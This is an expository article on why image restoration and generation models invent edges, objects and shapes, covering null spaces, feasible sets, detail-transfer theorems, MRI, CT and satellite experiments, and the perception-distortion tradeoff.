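# Why image models invent edges, objects and shapes

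## What counts as an invented structure?

Image models are programs that learn from large collections of pictures to restore, generate, recognise or describe images. They sometimes output an edge, an object or a shape that nothing in their input supports, and present it as real. Most papers call this hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer word.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration give a clear example in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*. They shrank computed tomography (CT) scans by a factor of four and had a neural network, trained on scans from six other patients, enlarge them again. One enlarged image of the abdomen shows two loops of bowel where the original shows one continuous loop, as well as a small plaque-like structure that the original lacks. Metal implants and incomplete scanning angles also spoil CT images,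 but they leave marks that a radiologist recognises at sight. The second loop looks like bowel, and the error became evident only when the researchers compared the output with the original. Their paper offers a way to automate this comparison, patch by patch, but a hospital that needed such a network would have no original to compare.

This error has two possible explanations. The shrunken scan held about one pixel for every sixteen in the original, so it may have been compatible with either one loop or two, and the network produced one of the possible versions. Or the shrunken scan may have had enough detail to determine the number of loops, and the network's output contradicted it.

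### What a measurement leaves open

A scanner, a camera or a shrinking operation turns a true image x into a measurement y through a known process called the forward model. For a linear instrument, the forward model is y = Ax + n, where A is a matrix and n is noise. A restoration model estimates x from y.

The smallest useful example is a two-pixel image measured by an instrument that records only the average of the pixels. The image (0.2, 0.8) has an edge, dark on the left and bright on the right, while (0.5, 0.5) is flat grey. Both give a measurement of 0.5, so no processing of that number can reveal whether there is an edge. The two images differ by (−0.3, 0.3), which averages to zero. Any change that raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the measurement unchanged, and together these changes make up the instrument's null space. *On hallucinations in tomographic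 image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses the null space to split any image into a part that the instrument records and a part that is invisible to it. For (0.2, 0.8), the recorded part is (0.5, 0.5) and the invisible part is (−0.3, 0.3), which is the entire edge.

An output is consistent if applying the forward model to it reproduces the measurement to within the noise. The answer (0.2, 0.2) fails this test because its average is 0.2, so anyone can reject it without knowing the true image. The answer (0.2, 0.8) passes whether or not it is true. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) calls an error an intrinsic hallucination if it violates the measurement and an extrinsic one if it agrees with the measurement but is false. The second bowel loop is intrinsic if the network contradicted its input. It is extrinsic if the network filled in detail that the input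 left undetermined, and then only the original scan or outside knowledge could expose it.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "feasible set" for all the realistic images that could have produced a given measurement. The size of this set depends on the instrument and on what counts as realistic. If pixels may take any value from 0 to 1, the two-pixel measurement leaves a continuous range of answers, from a hard edge in one direction through flat grey to a hard edge in the other. If the only realistic images are edges with a contrast of 0.6, only two answers remain, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). General knowledge about images then narrows the possibilities a great deal but still doesn't determine which side is dark.

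### What a model brings to the image

To choose within the feasible set, a model needs some view of which images are likely. What it treats as likely before it looks at the present input is its prior. The likelihood is the probability of the measurement if a given image were the true one. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the range of possible images or answers with their probabilities once the input is in:

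posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

Suppose nine in ten desks in a collection of photographs have a keyboard on them. Before anyone looks at the relevant patch of a new desk photograph, the odds of a keyboard are 9 to 1. If the patch lies in deep shadow and would look the same with or without a keyboard, the odds don't change, and the posterior probability of a keyboard is 0.9, based entirely on the scene. Now suppose instead that a patch like this one is five times as common on desks without a keyboard. The odds become 9 to 5, and the probability falls to 9/14, or about 0.64. A keyboard is still the better bet, even though the local evidence (the information in the pixels at the structure's own location) points clearly against it. Absence becomes the better bet only when the evidence against a keyboard exceeds 9 to 1.

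This reasoning is correct. If nine in ten of the desks the model is shown have a keyboard, then about 64 of every 100 desks with such a patch have one. But in an office where only half the desks have a keyboard, the same pixels leave a true probability of 1/6, about 0.17, while a model that still uses the old prior outputs 0.64. This kind of difference between the images a model learned from and those it works on is called a distribution shift.

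Few networks carry out the multiplication as written. A generative model learns the distribution of images and draws new ones from it, either freely or to fit a text prompt. A discriminative model learns to map an image directly to an answer, such as the probability of the label "keyboard", without representing how likely the image itself was. The nine in ten still affects the answer, because training rewards higher scores for "keyboard" when the image shows a desk, but nobody can read it off as a separate number.

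Restoration models come in both forms. Bhadra and colleagues tested a U-Net, a network that maps a poor reconstruction directly to a better one. Its prior is implicit in its training images and architecture. Kim and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates an image from noise over many small steps, and pushed each step towards agreement with the measurement. The desk calculation therefore gives what a perfect reasoner would conclude, and real models can depart from it in either direction.

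### Three definitions under one word

Many papers count a structure as a hallucination when it is absent from the true scene. *CHEM* (2025) gives an example from astronomy, where researchers who sharpen galaxy images count a detected object as a hallucination if its centre is more than five pixels from the centre of every object in the true image. Iagaru and colleagues define the idea formally. If x is the true image and d is a false detail such that x + d is also a realistic image, a model hallucinates d at size η when its output is within η of x + d and at least η away from x. In the two-pixel case, with flat grey as the truth and (0.2, 0.8) as the output, the distance from the truth is about 0.42, so the false edge counts as a hallucination at any size up to that. Whether a detail counts also depends on how one measures distance. A false lesion adds little to a distance averaged over a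 whole scan, so Iagaru and colleagues measure within small regions.

Other researchers consider whether the measurements support the structure. Bhadra and colleagues describe hallucinations as incorrect features that come from the prior and "cannot be produced from the measurements". In one test, they simulated magnetic resonance scans, corrupted the data with phase noise, and reconstructed the images by three methods, only one of which had learned from training images. The same structure, absent from the true object, appeared in all three outputs. Bhadra and colleagues did not class it as a hallucination because it came from the corrupted data rather than the priors.

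A third definition compares the output with the training data. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studies models that generate images from scratch. It defines a hallucination as a sample whose probability under the real data distribution is zero or nearly zero, such as a hand with six fingers.

These definitions disagree about quite ordinary cases. The verdicts below assume that every hand in the training data has five fingers.

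| Case | Absent from the true scene? | Unsupported by the input? | Outside the training distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second loop of bowel | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Edge between two averaged pixels, guessed correctly | No | Yes | No |
| False structure from phase noise | Yes | No | Depends on the structure |
| Six-fingered hand from a text prompt | No true scene exists | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful restoration of a photograph of a real six-fingered hand | No | No | Yes |

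The definitions contradict each other in one respect. Iagaru and colleagues require a hallucinated image to be realistic, meaning that it belongs to the set of images that could occur, while Aithal and colleagues require it to fall outside that set. A result about one kind may not apply to the other, even though both are called hallucinations.

Some definitions of hallucination combine several conditions. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) counts content as a hallucination if it is meaningful rather than random noise, the reconstruction procedure introduced or amplified it, and it is not faithful to the true image in a way the measurement justifies. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, another group of FDA researchers, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), discuss the same bowel image and add plausibility as a condition. They call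 an error a hallucination if it could pass for the truth, and an ordinary artifact if it is obvious. Plausibility depends on who is looking, so the same false structure might count as a hallucination for a patient and as an artifact for a radiologist. A synthetic image that portrays no real individual has no real scene to be compared with, so they compare it with the anatomical knowledge in the training data as a whole. A generated picture that shows several optic discs at the back of one eye therefore counts as an error.

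Experts find the category hard to apply even when they have a definition. Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark hallucinated patches in 50 images. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.30, where 1 is perfect and the usual standard is above 0.60. Two annotators are very few, but the result fits Iagaru and colleagues' view that the category's boundary depends on what the application can tolerate.

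Support from the input is the most useful test for comparing restorers, generators, recognisers and describers, because all of them have an input but only some have a true scene to check against. A fabrication is therefore structure in a model's output that is presented as real but that the input does not support. This includes guesses that happen to be correct, which seems right, since the same guess may be false for the next patient and would look no different. In practice, researchers mostly identify fabrications by finding that they are false, so measured rates usually leave out the correct guesses.

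### Additions, omissions and confidence

A model can also remove something real. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) uses "false positive" for an added detail, such as a brain tumour that exists only in the reconstruction, and "false negative" for a real detail that the method removes. Its example of a false negative is a network trained to reconstruct images made of ellipses. Given an image that also contained a bird and a logo, the network erased both. It also distorted the ellipse directly above them, although it had seen many ellipses in training.

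Kc and colleagues call both errors hallucinations, one additive and the other subtractive. Calling the removal of real structure an omission is clearer, because it leaves nothing in the output to point to. Both errors can have the same cause, however. If the true pixels are (0.2, 0.8) and the model outputs (0.5, 0.5), it has left out an edge for the same reason it might add one elsewhere. The measurement was consistent with both an edge and flat grey, and the prior favoured one of them, so flat grey is also a guess. The definition used by Bhadra and colleagues counts some omissions as hallucinations. Under it, a method that leaves the invisible part of the image blank has no hallucinations there, because it used no prior, but fine structures that other methods smoothed away do count, because a prior caused the smoothing.

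"Confident" also has two uses: it can describe how an output looks or the probability a model assigns to it. A restored scan comes with no probabilities, so it is confident only in the sense that it is a single sharp picture with no sign of doubt. A fluent sentence that mentions a keyboard is confident in the same way. An object detector may instead attach a score of 0.9 to its keyboard, which one can check by testing whether about nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 exist. Evidence that an output looks certain does not establish that the model assigns it a high probability. A system with a posterior of 0.64 for a keyboard may print only the word "keyboard", leaving out the 0.36 probability that there isn't one. In the two-pixel case with two realistic edges, a model might rate them equally likely and still draw one of them crisply.

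### Guessing that is often right

It can still be reasonable to fill in what the input does not show. When a cup hides the corner of a book, the corner is almost certainly there, and people and programs are right to assume so. Vision researchers call this amodal completion. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) points out that several answers may be acceptable, so it tests whether a completed object has the right outline and belongs to the right category.

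Human vision constantly fills in missing information, and experiments suggest that people recognize some of these guesses as guesses. In *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026) showed 46 people lines tilted at most two degrees from vertical. Sometimes a disc covered the middle half of the line. People judged the tilt about as accurately as with the full line, but they reported slightly less confidence. This shows that a gap people can see lowers their trust in what they perceive. It does not measure how well they guess the hidden middle, because the visible ends are enough to judge the tilt.

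A gap that people cannot see has the opposite effect. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, and the brain fills the hole from the surroundings. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) asked 24 people which of two striped patches lacked a small inset. They placed one patch over the blind spot, where any inset would be invisible. When the two looked identical, the sensible choice was the patch in full view, but people showed a 15% preference for the one over the blind spot. Part of this reflects a general preference for the outer half of the visual field, since a repeat of the experiment found a bias of nearly 7% at a control location above the blind spot, but the bias at the blind spot was still larger. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports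 similar overconfidence at the centre of gaze in dim light, where the eye has another gap.

The enlarged CT scan resembles the blind spot more than the covered line, because the finished picture doesn't show which parts were measured and which were filled in. A reader therefore has no cue to trust the second loop less than the rest of the abdomen. It is reasonable to infer the course of a bowel from what bowels usually look like, but wrong to present that inference without marking it.

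## Must a model invent detail when measurements are incomplete?

When several realistic images fit the same measurement, every restoration model gets at least one of them wrong, however well it is trained. That error isn't always invented detail, because the model can instead blur the uncertain part or leave it blank. Iagaru and colleagues prove results about both error and invention, but the results about invention need stronger assumptions. Their theory uses the forward model, a limit on the noise, and a set of images that count as realistic. It doesn't use probabilities, so common and very rare images have equal weight.

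### How wrong a model must be

For any measurement y, take the two members of the feasible set F(y) that lie furthest apart. The distance between them is the set's diameter. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements ("kernel" is another name for the null space):

kernel size = largest value of diam F(y) over all y

In the two-pixel example, suppose that (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) are the only realistic images with an average of 0.5. They differ by 0.6 in each pixel, so the distance between them is √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85. A model receives 0.5 in both cases and returns the same output. The path from one image to the other through that output can't be shorter than the direct distance, so the two errors add up to at least 0.85, and one of them must be at least 0.42. The same argument shows that, for any instrument and any method, a restoration model errs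 by at least half the kernel size on some input.

Flat grey, (0.5, 0.5), has the smallest worst-case error, since it lies 0.42 from both edges. But flat grey isn't a realistic image here, so a model that must return a realistic image has to draw one of the edges. Its error is zero if it draws the true edge and 0.85 if it draws the other, so requiring a realistic output doubles the worst-case error in this example.

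Noise makes feasible sets larger. If the instrument's reading can be off by any amount less than 0.05, then the images (0.2, 0.8), which averages 0.50, and (0.2, 0.9), which averages 0.55, can both produce a reading of 0.52. Any two images can produce the same reading if their averages differ by less than 0.1, twice the noise limit. A blurred photograph has the same problem even if the blur has no null space, because blurring can shrink a fine detail's effect on the photograph until it is weaker than the noise.

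The null spaces of real instruments are very large. Gottschling and colleagues describe a magnetic resonance (MRI) image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 unknown values, reconstructed from a quarter as many measurements. That leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing the data. Most of those changes would make an image of a brain unrecognizable as a brain, so the number doesn't measure how many realistic alternatives there are.

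### Accuracy on one image can cause a false detail in another

This line of work began with a concern about stability. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Vegard Antun and colleagues reported that deep learning typically yields unstable reconstruction methods, in which a tiny change to the measurement can greatly change the image. According to Gottschling and colleagues, the paper also introduced the now common test of adding small details absent from the training data and checking whether a network reproduces them. It also found that extra measurements improve the accuracy of standard methods but not always that of networks.

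Gottschling and colleagues, a group that includes Antun, then looked for a common cause of instability and hallucination and traced both to the null space. Their simplest theorem takes only a few steps:

1. A model restores an image containing some detail d, and its error is at most δ.
2. The detail is nearly invisible to the instrument, changing the measurement by at most δ.
3. The model is stable, so a change in the measurement changes its output by at most L times as much.
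4. The model now receives a measurement of the same image without the detail, with noise of at most δ. This measurement differs from the earlier one by at most 2δ, so the output moves by at most 2Lδ.
5. The new output is therefore within (1 + 2L)δ of the image that contains the detail.

With δ = 0.01 and L = 5, the output lies within 0.11 of the wrong image. If the detail's size is 0.85, the model has clearly drawn it where it doesn't exist. The paper calls this detail transfer, because a detail from one image, typically a training image, appears in the restoration of another.

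Researchers drew two shapes on a brain scan, a Mickey Mouse and a thumb, and trained a network to restore that scan from a fifth of the full measurements. The Mickey Mouse lay in the null space, so those measurements did not record it, while the thumb left a strong trace in them. When the network received measurements of the same brain without the shapes, it added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. In a similar experiment with CT data from 50 angles, a network added the letters "SIAM" to a clean scan. The researchers planted the detail in both cases, so the experiments confirm that a network can learn to invent detail the measurements don't record, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

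Iagaru and colleagues use "detail transfer" for any false detail that meets their definition of a hallucination, whether or not it comes from a particular training image. To meet it, the model's output must stay close to the false image (the true image with the detail added) for a whole set of noise patterns. If a model returns several outputs for one measurement, all of them must be close to the false image. The definition therefore covers details that a model adds systematically, but not a detail that appears in one output among many.

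They then show that a consistent model can transfer only details that barely affect the measurement. Both the true image and the false one must reproduce the data to within the noise, so their noise-free measurements can differ by at most twice the noise limit. The averaging instrument has a noise limit of 0.05, so the two averages can differ by at most 0.1. A consistent model could wrongly brighten one pixel by 0.1, which raises the average by 0.05, but not by 0.3, which would raise it by 0.15. It could also reverse the entire edge, because that leaves the average unchanged.

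A false detail can therefore change the image a lot while barely changing the measured data. Kim and colleagues generate hallucinations on purpose to test detectors, and they use a filter to reject unsuitable examples. For false details that agree with the measurement, the filter reduced the error in the measurement while increasing the change to the image by more than 56%.

Iagaru and colleagues also prove a result about two images that give the same measurements when only one contains a certain detail. For errors up to half the size of the detail, a consistent model with realistic outputs transfers the detail to the other image if and only if it is accurate on the image that really has it. In the two-pixel case, a model that returns (0.2, 0.8) for a reading of 0.5 is right or wrong depending only on which object was in front of the instrument. Researchers can apply this result by checking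 the model's accuracy on the image that contains the detail, without knowing the true image behind a new measurement.

### When a false detail is unavoidable

The strongest result in the paper has the title "Transfer of Small Details is Inevitable". It applies to any measurement with at least two realistic explanations, as long as the model returns only realistic images. Choose any size η below half the diameter of the feasible set. The model will invent a detail of size η for at least one possible true image if either of these conditions holds:

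- it is too stable, meaning that its outputs stay within η of one image whatever the noise does to the measurement
- it is consistent, and its outputs for this measurement all lie within η of one another.

The reason is that a small cluster can't be close to both ends of a large set. Suppose η = 0.4 in the two-pixel case, just below the limit of 0.42. If all outputs lie within 0.4 of (0.2, 0.8), they are all at least about 0.45 from (0.8, 0.2). If the true image is (0.8, 0.2), the model has drawn the edge the wrong way round. "Small" means only "less than half the set's diameter", which in this example is large enough to include the image's only feature, its edge. The result also applies to every consistent model that returns a single realistic image, since a single output has no spread.

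Making the model less stable is a poor solution. Suppose the instrument measures (0.2, 0.8) as 0.50 and (0.81, 0.21) as 0.51, and a model uses this difference to restore both images to within 0.01. A change of 0.01 in the reading must then change the output by about 0.83, which is 83 times as much. Gottschling and colleagues prove more generally that a model must be unstable to be accurate on two images that are far apart but produce nearly the same data. Noise larger than 0.01 will sometimes make such a model output one edge instead of the other.

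They also prove that random noise has a nonzero, though possibly very small, probability of triggering these failures. In one of their experiments, ordinary random noise caused a network called DeepMRI-net to erase a real feature from a scan.

Engineers often add noise to the training measurements to make a network more stable, but this can also make it less accurate. Gottschling and colleagues compared three networks trained on the same images. The one trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, and the one trained with high noise was the reverse. Iagaru and colleagues argue that training with noise doesn't protect against hallucination, because stability is one of the conditions that make it inevitable. They acknowledge that the loss of accuracy may help, since a model that is less accurate on the image with the detail no longer meets the exact condition for transferring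 it.

Three ways around the theorem remain:

- A model can return both (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Its outputs are then not all close to one false image, so it hasn't transferred a detail under the definition. One of the two is still wrong by 0.85, but the reader can see that the measurement didn't settle the matter. For this to help, the spread has to reflect what the instrument left open. Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, warn that it can also include uncertainty from the model's own inference.
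- A model can return flat grey. This isn't a realistic image in the example, so the theorem doesn't apply, though the minimum error of 0.42 does.
- The instrument can measure more. One extra reading of the left pixel alone would separate the two edges and reduce the feasible set to a single image, provided that the noise is small enough.

Only the extra measurement reduces the error that every model must make. A model doesn't have to invent detail just because its measurement is incomplete, but it does if it must also give one realistic answer, which is what users usually ask for.

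### Digits, brain scans and satellite images

Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks. The simplest used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They blurred the digits and shrank them from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, then trained three networks of the same type to reverse the process, leaving out the digits 1, 3 and 4. The training differed only in the noise in the small images, which had a size of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The most similar small images in the collection were between 0.2 and 0.4 apart, so the noise was large enough to make some digits indistinguishable.

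The researchers inspected the restorations of the first 100 test images by eye. Without noise, the network restored the images almost perfectly, including the digits it had never seen. With noise of 0.3 it invented some features, and with noise of 0.6 it did so more often and the invented features were worse. It restored one 4 as a 9. The team shrank this false 9, made 50 versions, each with fresh noise, and restored them. Every result was closer to the 9 than to the true 4.

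The experiment supports the claim that lost information leads networks to invent detail. It also counts against the simpler explanation that networks invent detail whenever an input contains something absent from their training data, since the noise-free network handled the missing digits well. But all three networks were trained without the same digits, so the comparison doesn't show how much that gap contributed once there was noise.

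The noise-free result also depends on the collection. The calculated kernel size is zero because no two MNIST digits shrink to exactly the same small image. But shrinking reduces each image from 784 values to 144, so handwritten digits outside the collection might shrink to identical images.

The definition also has a problem in the digit examples, because it applied both to the 4 that became a 9 and to a correctly restored 7. It applied to the 4 for sizes between 0.70 and 0.90 and to the 7 for sizes between 0.17 and 0.37, where size is the average difference per pixel in the affected region. So someone still has to decide how large a difference must be before it matters.

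The second task was to reconstruct brain scans from accelerated MRI. An MRI scanner records an image as spatial frequencies, line by line, and skipping lines saves time. The researchers simulated a scan eight times faster than normal by keeping the 22 central lines and a regular sample of the rest. They first searched a public collection of more than 16,500 brain images for two scans whose measurements were similar enough to be confused, and found none.

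They therefore made their own pairs by taking a detail from one patient's scan, removing the part that the accelerated scanner would have recorded, and blending the remainder into another patient's scan. The original and altered scans then gave almost identical data, so a U-Net restored both to nearly the same image. Its error depends on which scan is taken as true, which in the table is the altered one.

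| Change to the scan | Did the detail keep its appearance? | Error in the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels added | Yes | Leaves out real vessels |
| Blood vessels removed | Yes | Draws vessels that don't exist |
| Central ventricle (a fluid-filled space) replaced | Yes | Draws the wrong ventricle |
| Pineal cyst added | Yes | Leaves out the cyst |
| Mass added | No, it changed considerably | Leaves out the remnant, if such a scan is realistic at all |

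Much of the mass lay outside the null space and would have shown up in the accelerated data, so no model consistent with a measurement of the healthy scan could invent it. The method can therefore identify details that such a model could not have invented, as well as details that it might have.

These scans are weaker evidence of fabrication than they first appear. In two of the four clear cases, the network leaves out something real, and only the case with the removed vessels is a straightforward example of added structure. In principle, a measurement that allows the network to leave out a cyst also allows it to add one, but the experiment doesn't show this network adding a cyst to a healthy brain. The altered scans are also artificial, and the argument holds only if a real patient could have such a scan.

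As an example of added detail in clinical use, Iagaru and colleagues cite an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for MRI. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues found new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. In two patients, false signals in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans confirmed that there were no lesions. However, "artifact" covers much more than invented anatomy, and the evaluation as cited doesn't trace the false signals to the null space.

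The team also replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans to compare the network's errors with the theoretical minimum. They discarded pairs whose measurements differed too much, pairs with inconsistent outputs, and pairs that the network restored too differently, which left 1,686. The larger error in each pair was usually above the minimum, which is half the distance between the two scans, but of the same order of magnitude. So the minimum is a reasonable guide to the size of the error where the theory's conditions hold. Because the team filtered the pairs, the result can't show how common such cases are.

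The third task used a diffusion model to sharpen Sentinel-2 satellite images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5 metres. In one image, the researchers changed buildings in good condition into buildings in poor condition. Almost all of the change fitted into the null space, so no model could tell the buildings' condition from the coarse image alone. When the researchers tried to remove a group of houses, the result was only a blur where the houses had been. The satellite had recorded most of the information about them, so houses shown by a model consistent with the measurements could be trusted.

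They also searched for ambiguity automatically. A collection of 179 image pairs is unlikely to contain two large images with the same coarse version, so they cut the images into more than 160,000 small patches. Many coarse patches then matched several sharp ones. One coarse patch of forest, for instance, was also compatible with farmland. In this test, the diffusion model's error came close to the theoretical minimum. The researchers conclude that its outputs lay near the middle of the feasible set, and that it was in effect not producing a sharp image. This is a larger-scale version of the flat grey answer, and it shows that a generative model can produce blur when information is missing.

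The same model gave more varied results in a test with pasted details. In one example, it produced 11 outputs for a single measurement, and these contained too many different details to count as a systematic hallucination. The example met the conditions of the researchers' theorem only after they selected seven of the outputs.

### Which images count as realistic

All of these results depend on the set of images that count as realistic. The two-pixel instrument shows how much. For a reading of 0.5 without noise:

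| Images counted as realistic | Diameter | Minimum worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Only (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Any two values from 0 to 1 with this average | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Every row uses the same instrument. If someone leaves (0.8, 0.2) out of the set because it has never appeared before, the problem counts as solved under the theory, but the first patient with that image gets a wrong result. Images of rare diseases are the kind that a collection may lack.

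The same dependence explains why missing measurements are sometimes harmless. Gottschling and colleagues note that methods based on sparsity, the assumption that a few simple patterns can describe an image, typically avoid detail transfer if the instrument meets certain conditions. Those conditions ensure that two sufficiently simple images give nearly the same data only if the images themselves are nearly the same. If the true image isn't simple enough, the guarantee no longer holds, and several studies have found that these methods can fail too.

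Researchers estimate the diameter from a finite collection of images. For each measurement, they find all the images in the collection that could have produced it and take the largest distance between any two. Iagaru and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the collection grows, so the worst-case error is at least half the estimate. A low estimate doesn't show that the worst-case error is low, because a larger collection might contain an alternative that this one lacks. In the MRI experiment, each feasible set had only two members, and the network's error sometimes exceeded the distance between them. With the full feasible set, the error of a consistent model with realistic outputs could never exceed the diameter.

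Good scores on every image tried so far don't prove that a model won't invent details in others. Gottschling and colleagues prove that for any model that does well on a finite set of images, there are infinitely many larger classes containing that set where the model invents details in almost all the other images. They also prove that a suitable algorithm could avoid this if it had information about the class. The theorem doesn't establish whether brain scans form such a class.

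Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, call hallucinations "an inescapable consequence" of solving inverse problems with deep networks. The theorems support this when a model must give one realistic answer to an ambiguous measurement, but not when only one realistic image fits the measurement. The same limits apply to any method, not only deep networks.

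They also don't show how often a model will be wrong. Suppose that nine in ten of the objects in front of the two-pixel instrument are (0.2, 0.8) and the rest are (0.8, 0.2). A model that always returns (0.2, 0.8) is wrong one time in ten, and a model that always returns (0.8, 0.2) is wrong nine times in ten, yet both have the same worst-case error of 0.85. Both must sometimes fail because a measurement is missing, but only the prior explains why a trained model would normally draw the dark pixel on the left.

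## Why are uncertain details drawn sharply?

A model that can't tell which of two edges is real could output their average, flat grey. Whether it does depends on how engineers train and run it. In the simplest case, a single value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a measurement gives no information about which. The two values could stand for the opposite edges in the two-pixel image, with 0 as flat grey.

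Suppose the true value is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If a model answers c, its squared error is (1 − c)² half the time and (1 + c)² the other half, an average of 1 + c². The average is lowest, at 1, when the model answers 0. But the true value is never 0, so anyone who knows the possible values can recognise the answer as artificial. A model that picks +1 or −1 at random is right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Its mean squared error is 2, but its answers look just like true values.

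The table adds two other models. In the last column, an ideal judge sees one value, equally likely to be a true value or a model's answer, and has to say which.

| Model's answer | Mean squared error | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0 half the time, otherwise a random draw | 1.5 | 75% |
| Always +1 | 2 | 75% |
| A random draw of +1 or −1 | 2 | 50%, the same as guessing |

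The posterior is 50:50 for all four models. The prior determines which answers look real, but it doesn't explain why a model outputs one of them instead of their average.

### What each training method rewards

A network trained to minimise mean squared error learns to estimate the posterior mean, the average of all the possible images weighted by their probabilities. If an edge could be in any of five places, the average is a gradual ramp. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, demonstrated this by adding heavy noise to an image made up of 100 small pictures, mostly handwritten digits. The posterior mean was a set of blurred digits that resembled nothing in the collection. Blur at least marks where the estimate is uncertain. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a paper on enlarging photographs, points out that generative models lose this signal, because their output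 can be sharp, detailed and completely wrong.

Choosing the single most probable image also avoids blur, but it can remove real content. In the digit experiment, this method returned more and more blank pictures as the noise increased. Although the collection held 54,000 digits and only 5,400 blanks, the blanks were all identical, so a blank was the most probable single picture.

An adversarial loss rewards realism directly. A second network learns to distinguish restored images from real ones, and the restoration model earns a better score when the second network fails. Engineers usually combine this with a penalty for inaccuracy:

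total loss = distortion + λ × adversarial loss

In the ±1 example, the second network would quickly learn to reject 0, so the adversarial term pushes the model towards +1 or −1, regardless of which is true. Blau and Michaeli trained several digit denoisers with λ between 0 and 0.3, and as λ increased, the outputs changed from blurred and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

Diffusion models also produce sharp images, although their networks usually learn by minimising squared error. The network receives a noisy image and estimates the average of the clean images that could have produced it. The sampler takes a small step towards that estimate, then repeats this at a slightly lower noise level. Suppose the noisy value in the ±1 example is 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the average of the possible true values is 0.12, which is only slightly closer to +1 than to −1. If the noise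 has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is 0.96. Random movements in the early steps therefore determine whether the value moves towards +1 or −1, and the later steps push it further the same way. Another run with different noise might end at −1. Restoration samplers also pull each step towards the measurement, but this pull has no effect on details in the null space, so those depend on the prior and the random noise.

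### The price of looking real

Blau and Michaeli turned this conflict into a theorem. They define distortion as the average difference between the output and the true image, by any measure of difference. They define perceptual quality by comparing two distributions, that of real images and that of the model's outputs. The divergence between them is zero when the distributions match, in which case even an ideal judge can only guess. The perception-distortion function gives the best realism available at each level of accuracy:

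P(D) = smallest divergence of any model whose average distortion is at most D

The theorem shows that P(D) never rises as D grows. For most common divergences the curve is also convex, so it is steepest where distortion is lowest. A model that is already very accurate can become more accurate only by becoming much easier to recognise as artificial. In the ±1 example, the curve is a straight line from an error of 1 to an error of 2, with the half-and-half model in the middle. The model that always answers +1 lies off the line because its error is as high as a random draw's, but it is only as realistic as the half-and-half model.

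Blau and Michaeli also prove that perfect realism can be reached with at most twice the minimum mean squared error. The posterior mean has that minimum error, which equals the posterior variance. A random draw from the posterior is perfectly realistic and has twice the error, because the draw and the true image are independent picks from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between such picks is twice the variance. Doubling the error lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the usual logarithmic measure of accuracy, by about 3 decibels.

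The added error can be much smaller. Suppose the true value follows a bell curve with variance 1 and the measurement adds noise of the same variance. The most accurate estimate is half the measurement, with an error of 0.50. Dividing the measurement by √2 instead gives estimates with the same distribution as the true values and an error of about 0.59.

Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 methods that enlarge photographs fourfold and found that none combined low distortion with high realism. The most realistic methods had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, which is close to the increase caused by sampling from the posterior. Blau and Michaeli measured realism with an automatic quality score, a rough substitute for the divergence in the theorem.

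Later work has made the trade-off more precise. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 paper by Freirich, Michaeli and Meir that gives exact formulas for squared error and one particular divergence. It also cites a 2023 result by Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad that as a model without random input approaches perfect realism, its sensitivity to small changes in the measurement grows without limit. In the ±1 example, such a model could match the true distribution only by using meaningless noise in the measurement as a coin toss, so a tiny change would flip its answer. Blau and Michaeli have also extended the theory to image compression, where the number of bits becomes a third quantity in the trade-off (*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, 2026).

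### Uncertainty as a property of the error

The low-error solution in the bell-curve example works only because the judge never sees the measurement. A judge who saw it would notice that every answer is the measurement divided by √2. Cohen and colleagues use this stricter test, in which the outputs for each measurement must have the same distribution as the true images that could have produced it. Only drawing from the posterior passes this test perfectly, and in the bell-curve example that gives an error of 1.0, double the minimum.

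They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error, given the measurement:

N = e^(2h/d) / (2πe)

Here h is the entropy of the error, which measures how widely its possible values spread, and d is the number of pixels. For a single value that follows a bell curve, N is the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is N calculated for the true image, given the measurement, and no model's error can have a lower N.

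The main theorem shows that a model's uncertainty is at least η times the inherent uncertainty, where η rises from 1 to 2 as realism improves. At perfect realism, the error is the difference between two independent draws from the posterior. The entropy power of that difference is at least the sum of the draws' entropy powers, which are equal, so the factor is two.

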